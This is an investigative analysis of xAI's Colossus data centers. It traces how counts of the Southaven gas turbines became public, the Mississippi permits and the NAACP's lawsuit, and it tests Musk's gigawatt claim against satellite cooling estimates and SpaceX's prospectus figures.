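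Musk's forecasts deserve less credit. Data Center Dynamics reported that in the summer of 2024 he was planning to add 300,000 B200s the following summer. Colossus 1 had 30,000 by July 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 110,000 that October. By those figures, the two sites together had less than half the planned number in October, some months after the target date.

Musk was often the only named source because the people who could have contradicted him had no duty to speak and good reasons not to. Nvidia knew how many chips it had shipped, but had reason not to contradict a customer worth billions of dollars. Employees and contractors could talk only anonymously. A government with the legal power to request Nvidia's shipment records could have learned how many chips were delivered, but not how many were plugged in.

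A correct count of working chips is a poor measure of how much computing they do. In 2026 The Information described an internal memo that put xAI's model FLOPs utilization at around 11 percent in recent weeks. This is the share of the chips' theoretical computing speed that goes into the calculations a model needs. A researcher at a rival company regarded 40 percent as a good result. At 11 percent, 100,000 chips do the useful work of 27,500 chips at 40 percent. The memo covered about 500,000 GPUs across the company, and no comparable figure is public for Colossus 1 in 2024, when Musk was announcing its size.

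## The Southaven power plant across the state line

The best public evidence of how much computing Colossus 2 could do came from the power plant that supplies it. The chips are in Memphis, and the gas turbines that power them are at 2875 Stanton Road South in Southaven, Mississippi. The grid supplied very little electricity to the data center until late 2026, so the turbines' capacity roughly limited how much power the chips could use.

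### A plant in one state for chips in another

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the turbines, identifies MZX Tech LLC as the owner of both the land and the plant. xAI wholly owns MZX Tech, a Wyoming company with its main office in Texas. Gaffney observed that black fabric on the fence hides most of the site from the road, although metal stacks rise above it.

Different agencies regulate the data center and the power plant, so the public records are split between two states. Shelby County's health department issues air permits in Memphis but has no authority in Mississippi, where the state environmental regulator, MDEQ, oversees the plant. Someone who searched only the Memphis records would have found a huge data center but hardly any of its power supply.

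*State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that MDEQ told xAI in 2025 that the turbines needed no air permit because they were "mobile", since they sat on trailers, and "temporary", since they would run for less than 12 months. MDEQ wrote that the exemption was "contingent" on both conditions. As in Memphis, the exemption meant xAI did not have to file an application listing its machines.

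xAI did not have to report additions either. In May 2026 MDEQ told Mississippi Today, the newsroom that published Rozier's article, that the company could bring in more trailer-mounted turbines without notifying the agency. When the reporters asked whether there was any limit, MDEQ answered that it was "evaluating the situation".

### From 18 turbines to 69

Turbine installation began on 1 August 2025, according to the notice of intent to sue that the NAACP sent in February 2026. Rozier reports that xAI brought in 18 turbines that August and had 27 by December. The company acknowledged 27 in January 2026, about five months after the first arrived and at most a few weeks after the last.

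Floodlight's thermal drone footage from late January showed that some of the turbines were running. Simon's article on the footage was public by 17 February. The NAACP's complaint also describes a nurse living less than a mile away who heard the turbines indoors and outdoors, particularly at night. Unlike the drone, the nurse was there every night, but could not tell by ear how many turbines were running.

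On 6 May, the NAACP asked the court for an emergency order to stop the turbines, which it said numbered 33. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that the NAACP's lawyers said xAI had added turbines after receiving the notice of 13 February. If xAI added all six new turbines after the notice, the public learned of them within 82 days.

The NAACP's emissions estimates suggest that the six new turbines differed from the first 27. In April it calculated that the 27 could emit just over 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 63 tons each. Its May figure for 33 turbines was 2,507 tons, an increase of about 130 tons for each new one. The estimate for fine particles also rose. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP with SELC, gives 180 tons for the 27 turbines, or less than 7 tons each. The figure for the 33 is 236 tons, an increase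 of about 9 tons for each new turbine. If the lawyers used the same method both times, the new turbines were larger, dirtier or both. The site's equipment was varied, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* covers one unusual batch.

The NAACP's count of 33 turbines was soon out of date, if it was not already. SELC obtained emails between MDEQ and Trinity Consultants, an environmental consulting firm, that put the number at 46, and WIRED reported on them. According to Rozier, the plant had 46 by May. The NAACP's lawyers were probably watching the plant as closely as anyone outside the company, but they went to court that month with the count of 33. MDEQ staff had a count in their email even though the agency did not require xAI to report new turbines.

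By June the number of turbines had reached 57, according to court filings cited by Mississippi Today and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). On 14 July Reuters reported correspondence that put it at 59. Stanciuc described this the same day as twice what xAI had admitted, which is true relative to the 27 it acknowledged in January. But the filings had shown almost as many a month earlier, so the plant would have seemed to double suddenly only to someone relying on the company's statements.

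The most complete count is in an MDEQ order of 30 July 2026, which lists 69 turbines. Rozier writes that the newest had started earlier that month and must stop by 14 July 2027. If the usual 12-month limit applies to them, they started around 14 July, 16 days before the order. The order came 363 days after installation of the first turbines began.

| Turbines | When they were in place | When the count became public | Where the count came from | Delay |
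|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | August to December 2025 | January 2026 | xAI | Up to about five months |
| 33 | By 6 May 2026 | 6 May 2026 | The NAACP's request for an emergency order | Up to 82 days for the six additions |
| 46 | By May 2026 | About May 2026 | Emails between MDEQ and Trinity Consultants | Unknown |
| 57 | By June 2026 | June 2026 | Court filings | Unknown |
| 59 | By mid-July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | Correspondence reported by Reuters | Unknown |
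| 69 | July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | MDEQ's order | About 16 days for the newest |

Gaffney puts the plant's capacity in July at about 1,775 megawatts, enough to power more than 1.4 million homes. That is almost 26 megawatts per turbine, more than twice the average for the 35 turbines photographed at Colossus 1 in March 2025. Applying the Colossus 1 average to Southaven would have given an estimate of about 830 megawatts.

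The 1,775 megawatts are still only a rough guide to the site's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated 946 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2 on 15 June, or about 1,320 for the whole site with cooling and other overheads. The turbines could produce about a third more than that. Part of the gap arose because xAI added about a dozen turbines between Epoch AI's estimate and MDEQ's order. A plant without a strong grid connection also needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance. In a statement that Rozier quotes, xAI said it regularly "reconfigure[s] power operations" to reduce noise, which suggests it had enough turbines to choose which ones to run.

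### The permit for 41 permanent turbines

While the temporary turbines ran without a permit, MZX Tech applied for one to build a permanent plant on the same site. The application created a public file of a kind that did not exist for the temporary turbines. MDEQ released a draft permit and supporting documents on 16 January 2026, according to an NAACP protest letter (2026). MDEQ held a public hearing on 17 February and had scheduled the comment period to close the same day. The state's permit board approved the permit on 10 March, 53 days after the draft was released.

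The NAACP called this process rushed and objected that the board was meeting on an election day, when some residents would have to choose between voting and attending. It counted over 200 residents at the February hearing and said nobody spoke in favor of the permit. Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported that xAI's representative told the board the permit would "unlock the power needed for the next era of AI innovation" and promised jobs and economic growth. All seven board members voted for the permit.

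The permit covers 41 turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, or about 29 megawatts each. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports the company's disclosure that the turbines would run continuously on a 114-acre site. The company also disclosed that they could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and over 1,300 tons of other harmful pollutants.

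The greenhouse gas figure can be used to check the plant's capacity. Running at 1.2 gigawatts for a full year, the plant would generate about 10.5 million megawatt-hours. At the fuel use listed for the portable turbines in Memphis, and with about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million Btu of natural gas, that would release about 5.9 million tons. The company's figure is slightly higher, so it evidently assumes all 41 turbines run at full power all year. Air permits normally use this kind of maximum, so the figure doesn't predict how hard the turbines will actually run. Even if the application had left out the megawatts, an analyst could have estimated the plant's size from the emissions.

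The permit file gave better warning of what was coming than any of the turbine counts. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 239 megawatts of IT power on 13 January, three days before MDEQ released the draft. If the draft described the same plant as the final permit, a reader could have known five months ahead that xAI was planning for several times as much. SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell confirmed the scale at a White House event about a week before the board's vote. E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines* reports that she committed xAI to developing 1.2 gigawatts as the supercomputer's "primary source" of power and promised the same for every additional data center.

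The March permit covered 41 turbines but not the ones already running, whose number grew that spring. Rozier reports that xAI still had no air permit for any of the 69 in July. Someone who read only the headline might have concluded that the permit's 41 turbines were the whole plant.

The permit was not a reliable upper limit on the data center's IT power either. The permitted 1.2 gigawatts can support about 860 megawatts of IT power if every turbine runs, using Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for overheads. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 had passed that by mid-June, before the permanent plant was finished. The temporary turbines made this possible, and TVA's grid can now supply some of the difference.

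In early November, MDEQ released details of the penalties for building in Southaven without water permits. Two weeks earlier, the company had told investors that it could face fines of up to an estimated $6.1 million, the Daily Press (2026) reported. In this case, an outsider would have learned of the problem sooner from the company's financial disclosures than from the regulator.

### The schedule for removing the temporary turbines

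MDEQ's July order required xAI to begin retiring the temporary turbines on 18 August 2026. Most have to stop by April 2027 and the last by 14 July 2027. The agency let 13 turbines run past their original 12-month deadline, three of them by up to five months. xAI had asked for more time because supply problems were delaying the permanent turbines.

These extensions are hard to reconcile with MDEQ's reason for exempting the turbines, because a turbine that runs for 17 months does not meet the condition that it run for less than 12. Mississippi Today asked MDEQ why it had extended the deadline, and the agency declined to add to what was in the order. The order did give residents a list of dates they could hold the company to, which they had lacked.

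The retirement dates also partly show when the turbines arrived. For a turbine without an extension, subtracting 12 months from its retirement date gives roughly the date it started. If most of the 69 must stop by April 2027, at least 35 had probably started by April 2026. That would make the NAACP's figure of 33 too low by at least two when its lawyers filed it in early May.

xAI presented the order as part of a planned transition. In the statement of 30 July it said that it was "rapidly removing" the mobile turbines as permanent power became available, and that it was investing in new emission controls for those still running. Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines*, drew attention to how long the removal would take.

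The company retired the first turbines roughly on time. SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026) reported on 31 August, 13 days after the starting date, that 11 turbines were off. That left 58, unless the company had brought in more since July. Turbines that are off may stay on the site for weeks, so an outsider would have needed a thermal camera or MDEQ's files to check the company's progress.

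Two events that fall should make the remaining turbines easier to retire. Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the permanent plant after the November hearing that Ireland covered, and Colossus 2 connected to TVA later that month.

### What the lawsuit added to the record

The NAACP filed its suit on 14 April 2026, 60 days after its notice. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, to order the best available pollution controls and to impose a penalty for every day of violation. It mainly argued that the plant had needed a major-source permit before construction began, because the turbines could, by the NAACP's estimate, emit nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold for nitrogen oxides.

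The plaintiffs made the same argument against the exemption for portable engines as in Memphis. Because MDEQ had accepted the exemption, the plaintiffs were in effect asking a federal judge to overrule the state's reading of its own air rules.

xAI moved to dismiss the case in June. It argued that its turbines were "mobile sources" under Mississippi's regulations and therefore needed no permit to build or operate. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) describes its other arguments. The company said that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members, and that the Clean Air Act gives states the main responsibility for meeting federal air standards. It also argued that the act's citizen-suit provision, which lets private parties sue polluters, is unconstitutional because only the executive branch can enforce federal law. Other companies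 have tried that argument, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear two cases that raised it.

xAI has a reasonable complaint, since the responsible agency, MDEQ, had told it that it needed no permit. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a law firm's note to clients, points out that a ruling for the plaintiffs would mean that a state agency's approval does not protect a company from private suits. Many businesses would find that alarming. But the residents' position would be worse if the agency's view were final, since MDEQ had not asked for a permit application on which they could comment.

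xAI's motion to dismiss warned that an abrupt loss of power would cause Grok "to largely cease to function" and would significantly disrupt other advanced AI services, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026), a summary by a legal news service. The NAACP had alleged that the plant powered Colossus 2 and that Colossus 2 powered Grok, and xAI's lawyers were now telling a judge much the same thing. The warning also implies that Colossus 2's chips were answering users' questions in June, since a halt in training alone would not stop an existing chatbot from working. Although xAI had an incentive to exaggerate how much Grok depended on the site, it had little incentive to invent the connection.

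### The Justice Department and the Pentagon's declaration

On 15 June, the Justice Department asked to join the case. *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* requested that the department be allowed to enter as a plaintiff, on the same side as the NAACP, and that the judge then dismiss the case "with prejudice", which would prevent the NAACP from filing the same claims again.

According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the department first cited Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive branch the power to carry out federal law. The department also argued that the Clean Air Act puts the government ahead of private citizens in deciding whom to pursue. It concluded that if the government may intervene in a citizen suit, the government may also dismiss one. Earthjustice objected in *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company,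 xAI* that this would let the department veto suits that communities had used against polluters for more than 50 years.

The department's other argument to the court was that cutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten American AI innovation and the country's defense. The Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer supported this in a sworn declaration that described Grok as one of only four proprietary frontier AI models then capable of supporting national-security applications. Gaffney notes that the Pentagon was also an xAI customer. It had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025.

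xAI went further in October. In a brief to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, it wrote that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". It cited declarations from the lower court as its evidence, Bot Mutiny reports, and did not name the conflict. Elsewhere in the brief it listed the "U.S. Department of War" as a customer that uses Grok in active operations.

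A dispute about pollution had produced a public statement that Grok was in use for military targeting, which no air permit or utility record would have revealed. But the declaration and the brief both served people who wanted to stop the lawsuit and had strong reason to emphasize how much depended on the turbines. The contract and the sworn evidence make it credible that the military uses Grok. It is much less certain that this use needed a significant share of Colossus 2, because answering one customer's questions, even an important customer's, can take a small fraction of the computing capacity of a site this large.

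### The rulings of October 2026

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown ruled on the government's motion, letting the EPA administrator intervene but holding that the Clean Air Act does not allow the government to end a citizen suit on its own. The government had already appealed in September, arguing that the court's delay amounted to a refusal. Brown called that appeal premature, and the Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case, The Dispute Index reports.

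The order required the government to file a formal pleading by 23 October if it wanted to take part. It filed one on the last day but used it to make the same argument. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) describes a complaint against the NAACP in which the government asks the court to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection.

A week later, on 30 October, Brown rejected xAI's own motion. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the main holdings from press reports. Brown held that the NAACP has the right to sue under the act and that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under the air rules EPA has approved for Mississippi. Brown also found that citizen suits do not take over the executive branch's power, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves.

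The judge did not find that xAI had broken the law, and the company can still contest the facts and the penalties. But he decided the main legal question, whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile, against xAI. Under that interpretation, MDEQ's exemption was wrong from the start. The government's new complaint is also unlikely to succeed before this judge because it depends on much the same view of Article II, although an appeals court might decide differently.

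Bot Mutiny noticed that CNBC and TechCrunch differed on the number and location of the turbines in their coverage of the ruling. CNBC gave the 27 in the complaint, while TechCrunch quoted SELC as saying that xAI had installed "at least 35" at "the Colossus site". The 35 matches SELC's count at Colossus 1 from the spring of 2025, so TechCrunch had probably used a statement about Memphis. By October neither number was accurate for Southaven, where MDEQ had listed 69 turbines in July.

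If MDEQ had adopted Brown's reading in 2025, xAI would have had to apply for a permit before it installed the first turbine. Mississippi's rules require the state to make information about such applications available for comment, as the NAACP points out in its complaint. Residents and analysts could then have read about the plant's planned size before August 2025. Instead, the first detailed description of any turbines at the site was the draft permit of January 2026, which covered 41 turbines that xAI had not yet built.

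## The one-gigawatt claim of January 2026 and the satellite images

On 17 January 2026, the day after MDEQ released its draft permit for the Southaven plant, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 was "now operational". He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it would grow to 1.5 gigawatts in April. Two days later, Epoch AI replied on X that the data center was running but probably would not reach a gigawatt until May. It wrote that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, "even in winter conditions". Blackwell is the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), a repost of a Tom's Hardware article, reproduces both posts and puts the site's cooling capacity at 350 megawatts.

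The article contains no response from xAI. It mentions only that someone asked Grok, whose output described the launch as possibly phased, but a chatbot's answer is not a company statement. xAI's own figures for the site first became public months later, in the SpaceX prospectus.

Meanwhile, news outlets repeated the claim as fact. Teslarati reported that xAI had brought the first gigawatt-scale training cluster online, and Komersant put the gigawatt threshold in the headline of its 18 January article, *Musk's company is the first in the world*.

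The figure of 550,000 chips comes from Musk's July 2025 post about Colossus 1, quoted in LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says xAI's 'Colossus 1' Supercluster With 230K GPUs*, not from his January post. For Colossus 2 he promised "the first batch of 550k GB200s & GB300s", which could mean a batch of 550,000 or the first part of an order of 550,000. LatestLY took it as a plan for the next five years. The gigawatt figure also started as a forecast. 512 Pixels' *Musk Confirms Second Memphis xAI Site Could Use One Gigawatt of Power* reproduces an earlier post in which Musk wrote that Colossus 2 "will be" the first gigawatt cluster. It also quotes The Daily Memphian's figure of about 3,500 megawatts for the highest demand ever recorded by MLGW, the Memphis utility. A gigawatt would be more than a quarter of that.

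### From fans to megawatts

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If the cooling equipment cannot remove this heat, the operator has to slow the chips or switch them off. Cooling capacity therefore limits how much IT power a site can sustain.

An analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment. Air-cooled chillers look like containers with a grid of small fans on top, while cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few much larger fans. The analyst then counts and measures the units. Epoch AI's statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, predicts a unit's capacity from its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans.

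Multiplying the capacity of one cooling unit by the number of units gives the total heat the site can remove. Some of that heat comes from power supplies and lighting, so Epoch AI divides the total by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power. The overhead is between 1 and the ratio of total site power to IT power, which Epoch AI takes to be 1.4 at sites like xAI's. To estimate the number of chips, the analyst divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and the network.

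Epoch AI checked the method at a Google data center in Omaha, where an image shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each. The model estimated the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed their water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

### The 119 chillers of August 2025

SemiAnalysis had applied the same reasoning to Colossus 2 five months before Musk's claim. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers in an image from 22 August 2025. They estimated the cooling capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, or about 1.7 megawatts per chiller, and thought this was enough for around 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers on 8 September and also estimated 200 megawatts. The two extra chillers may have been installed in the 17 days between the images.

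Two hundred megawatts for 110,000 chips is about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs uses about 131 kilowatts, which fits Epoch AI's description of such racks as using over 100 kilowatts. "GB200" must therefore mean a single GPU here. If it meant the unit with two GPUs, there would be 220,000 GPUs, and a rack of 72 would use only 65 kilowatts.

In the images, Ontiveros and colleagues saw neither a substation nor turbines beside the building. They traced its power to the plant in Southaven through the new lines and batteries between the two sites. They reported that seven 35-megawatt turbines were running there, or 245 megawatts in total. That was enough to power the first 110,000 chips, but not the cooling and other overhead as well.

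For 550,000 chips, every figure is five times as large:

| What the figure covers | Per GB200 | 110,000 chips | 550,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis's estimate from cooling | 1.8 kW | 200 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Servers only, from the prospectus | 1.9 kW | 210 MW | 1,050 MW |
| All IT equipment (servers × 1.14) | 2.2 kW | 239 MW | 1,197 MW |
| Whole site (IT × 1.4) | 3.0 kW | 335 MW | 1,676 MW |

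So the figures of 550,000 chips and one gigawatt are consistent only if the gigawatt covers little more than the servers. The whole site would need about two-thirds more power. The 350 megawatts of cooling that 3DTested reported could have cooled about 190,000 chips at SemiAnalysis's rate, or about 160,000 at 2.2 kilowatts per chip, the rate that covers all the IT equipment.

GB300s use slightly more power than GB200s, so a mixture of the two would have needed even more. xAI could in theory have installed all 550,000 and limited each to about 0.64 kilowatts, a third of what it needs at full speed. This possibility is presumably why Epoch AI wrote "at full power".

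### How far off the cooling estimate could be

The main uncertainty is the capacity of each unit. The same chiller removes more heat when its fans turn faster, and a satellite image doesn't show their speed. Epoch AI writes that the true capacity could be twice or half what its model predicts. The predictions have been between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values it could find. That range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data, and many of the reference values are estimates from chip counts.

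Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a bigger error. Epoch AI first treated the fans at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin as cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which use air alone. xAI was adding condensers at Colossus 2 that winter, so an analyst could have made the same mistake there and produced an estimate closer to Musk's number.

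Cold weather helps the company. The same chillers can support more chips in January than in July because they shed heat more easily into freezing air. Epoch AI accounted for this in its post.

Equipment can also sit on the site for weeks before anyone connects it, so counting it can overstate the power in use. FAS considers ordinary satellite images much better for tracking construction than operations, because a finished data center changes little on the outside apart from the cars in its parking lot. It suggests thermal satellites as a next step. One of them, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026, two months too late to check Musk's claim. It can resolve details as small as 3.5 meters, which may be enough to tell a working row of chillers from an idle one.

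Epoch AI can get low-resolution images about every three days if the sky is clear, but high-resolution ones are sporadic. FAS puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. The dated entries in Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 2 from September 2025 to June 2026 are between 41 and 86 days apart, and a site growing this fast can double in that time. By luck, the timeline has an entry for January 13, four days before Musk's post.

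None of these errors would make the claim true. Even if the chillers and condensers had twice the capacity that Epoch AI estimated, the site would have had only 700 megawatts of cooling, but 550,000 chips needed at least 1,000. Some cooling could also have been out of the satellite's view, since some data centers keep water-cooled chillers indoors. But to make up the 650 megawatts missing under Epoch AI's original estimate, xAI would have needed nearly 400 unseen chillers like those SemiAnalysis counted in August.

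FAS's own results make the method look less precise. For Colossus 1, its study reports a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts based on the cooling equipment, compared with a published capacity of 300. The range includes the published figure but is wide enough to fit the site before or after a major expansion. It also comes from Epoch AI's calculations, and the study's author helped label the images for Epoch AI's database, so the range is not an independent check on Epoch AI's work.

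FAS got a narrower estimate from a substation at Colossus 1. In July 2024, MLGW had marked two of the site's substations on a satellite image, with their capacities. A third appeared later and was about the same size as the one marked 150 megawatts, so FAS inferred that it would also supply 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's plans. This method wouldn't have worked at Colossus 2 in January 2026, because the site had no utility supply.

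FAS also describes a dispute similar to the one over the gigawatt claim. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the "steel structures" of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. A company can often defend an early announcement this way, so how it defines its terms matters as much as what the images show.

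### Why 350 and 239 megawatts can describe the same month

Epoch AI's timeline now puts Colossus 2's IT power at 239 megawatts on 13 January 2026. That implies about 335 megawatts for the whole site, and the cooling has to handle an amount somewhere between those two figures. On that basis, the 350 megawatts of cooling was slightly more than the site needed and is largely consistent with Epoch AI's IT power figure.

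The two figures also come from different evidence. The 350-megawatt estimate came from satellite images in January. The 239-megawatt figure is the 210 megawatts that the prospectus later gave for the first 110,000 GB200s, multiplied by 1.14 to include the rest of the IT equipment. Epoch AI trusts estimates based on known chips more than those based on cooling, so it presumably replaced its January estimate when the prospectus came out.

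Some of the cooling was probably installed for chips that were not yet running. Epoch AI's entry for 13 January describes a new array of condensers as almost complete and two more under construction, with extra chillers, batteries and turbines already in place. All of this had been added since October, yet the timeline lists the same IT power for both dates. The equipment was very likely for the second cluster, which Epoch AI counts from April.

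The January estimate compares well with the later figure. Dividing 350 megawatts by an overhead of 1.4, the highest that Epoch AI's method allows at this site, gives 250 megawatts of IT power, and a lower overhead gives up to 350. An outsider with one good image would therefore have overestimated the later figure by 5 to 46 percent. Musk's gigawatt, taken as IT power, was more than four times that figure.

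### April, June and November 2026

By 6 April the first array of condensers was running and the second was about half built. Epoch AI estimates that the site's IT power was 490 megawatts on that date and its total power was 686 megawatts. Musk had promised 1.5 gigawatts for April.

The estimate for 15 June is 946 megawatts, or about 1,320 for the whole site. Like the figures for January and April, it is the company's number for server power multiplied by 1.14, but this increase is harder to verify because the prospectus described the last 400 megawatts as a coming expansion. To judge whether the expansion had happened, Epoch AI did its own calculations, which showed that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. Both are lower than 946 but easily within the method's error, and they support the conclusion that most of the new capacity was there.

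A June version of Epoch AI's data still listed this step as due on 1 July. Epoch AI later moved the date forward to the 15th. The correction is only two weeks, but it shows how much the dates in such a timeline depend on hindsight.

Epoch AI's January forecast that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt by May was about right. Epoch's "1 GW" refers to the site's total power, which requires 714 megawatts of IT power if the ratio of total to IT power is 1.4. Colossus 2 passed that level between 6 April and 15 June, probably around 10 May if its power grew steadily between those dates.

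Epoch AI's previous forecast was worse. In November 2025, it expected the site to pass a gigawatt in February 2026, only a month after Musk's eventual claim. The same announcement said xAI projected 12 months of construction, which would end in February 2026 if counted from the start of land clearing, so Epoch AI had probably based its forecast on the company's schedule. The January image showed that the site was behind both Musk's claim and Epoch AI's forecast.

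Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and ranked it second, behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts, which made it the largest known AI data center. The date of the revision doesn't show when xAI installed the equipment, which could have been at any time since the summer.

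### Which gigawatt?

Musk did not define the word. The table compares its possible meanings, using Epoch AI's estimates of IT power and the factor of 1.4 it uses to convert them to power for the whole site.

| Meaning of "gigawatt" | January 2026 | When it passed 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| IT power at Colossus 2 | 239 MW | After 15 June, and by late November 2026 |
| Total site power at Colossus 2 | 335 MW | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
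| IT power at both Memphis sites | 579 MW | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
| Total site power at both Memphis sites | 811 MW | By 6 April 2026 |
| Generating capacity in Southaven | Roughly 600 MW | By mid-May 2026 |
| Planned size of the permanent power plant | 1,200 MW | Already true |

Even the most generous count of working computers, which adds Epoch AI's 340 megawatts for Colossus 1, fell short of a gigawatt. A power engineer could also naturally use "a gigawatt" to mean generating capacity. In January, xAI acknowledged only 27 turbines at the Southaven plant, which could have produced roughly 600 megawatts at an average of about 22 megawatts each. That average comes from Cleanview's mid-May figures for the plant, which put it at about 1.3 gigawatts with an estimated 59 turbines.

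The claim is true only if it refers to xAI's plans. The permanent plant in MDEQ's permit file was to produce 1.2 gigawatts, and Ontiveros and colleagues had reported in September 2025 that xAI accounted for 1,140 megawatts of one turbine supplier's order book, about 240 of them at Colossus 1. In that sense, Musk was announcing that the first part of a future gigawatt cluster had begun to work. But he called the cluster operational and said it would be upgraded to 1.5 gigawatts within three months, so a reader would be unlikely to understand his post that way. In July 2024 he had likewise described Colossus 1 by its full 100,000 chips when only some of them could have been running.

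Epoch AI expects a data center to use 60 to 80 percent of its power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so Colossus 2 was probably using 200 to 270 megawatts on a typical day in January. Cooling equipment also cannot show whether the chips were running as a single training cluster, as Musk's wording implied, or handling many separate jobs.

The claim that Colossus 2 was first is also doubtful. On 6 November, Epoch AI's ranking had Amazon's New Carlisle site above a gigawatt of IT power and Colossus 2 below it. Amazon's site therefore reached a gigawatt first, unless the equipment behind the later revision was already running by then.

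The 550,000 chips, or their equivalent, did arrive. Epoch AI's late November estimate is 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or about 580,000 GPUs at the ratio it uses for the first cluster. Musk's January 2026 claim was about four months early if "gigawatt" meant total site power, and at least five months early, perhaps ten, if it meant IT power. Adding two months to his date, which roughly worked for Colossus 1, would have been too little under either definition.

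## What the SpaceX prospectus disclosed

SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May 2026, four months after Musk announced a gigawatt at Colossus 2. Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) described it as the first official look at the company's finances. The prospectus also gave the number of chips in three xAI clusters, the power they used and how many days xAI took to bring each one online.

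### Why a prospectus is stronger evidence than a post

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must register its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling them to the public. The prospectus is the main part of the registration statement. The company must disclose material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If the statement is false or misleading about such a fact when it takes effect, people who bought the shares can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. As chief executive, Musk had to sign the statement, so he could also be sued personally.

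Investors can also sue for fraud over a false post on X, but they usually have to prove that the poster knew it was false or was reckless. xAI's shares were not publicly traded when Musk made his claims about Colossus, so few people would have been able to sue over those claims.

The SEC doesn't check the megawatt figures in a prospectus. The cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed on the adequacy or accuracy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The threat of a lawsuit also deters large errors more than small ones. SpaceX was offering about $75 billion in shares, so an error of 10 megawatts in one cluster would hardly have mattered to a buyer.

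SpaceX submitted the first version of its prospectus to the SEC on 30 March as *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1, Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That draft calls Colossus 2 "MACROHARD", a name it also uses for a software project, so a search for "Colossus II" would miss the relevant passage. Reuters had seen a version by 21 April, when *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (Wang, 2026) reported that the risk section was far more cautious than Musk's public statements. That article was about data centers in orbit, not Memphis. The main passage on Colossus is the same in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 1 June, and in the second amendment two days later.

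### Three clusters and a larger one to come

| Cluster | Chips | "Compute power" | Time to bring it online | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first | About 100,000 H100s | About 130 MW | 122 days | 1.3 kW |
| Colossus 2, first | About 110,000 GB200s | About 210 MW | 91 days | 1.9 kW |
| Colossus 2, second | 110,000 GB300s | 220 MW | 64 days | 2.0 kW |
| Colossus 2, next phase | At least 220,000 GB300s | Over 400 MW | Not given | About 1.8 kW, from the two minimums |

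SpaceX does not define "compute power" in its glossary. It writes that the sites have additional power capacity "for data center operations", which suggests the compute power figures leave out cooling. Epoch AI takes them to cover only the servers that hold the GPUs.

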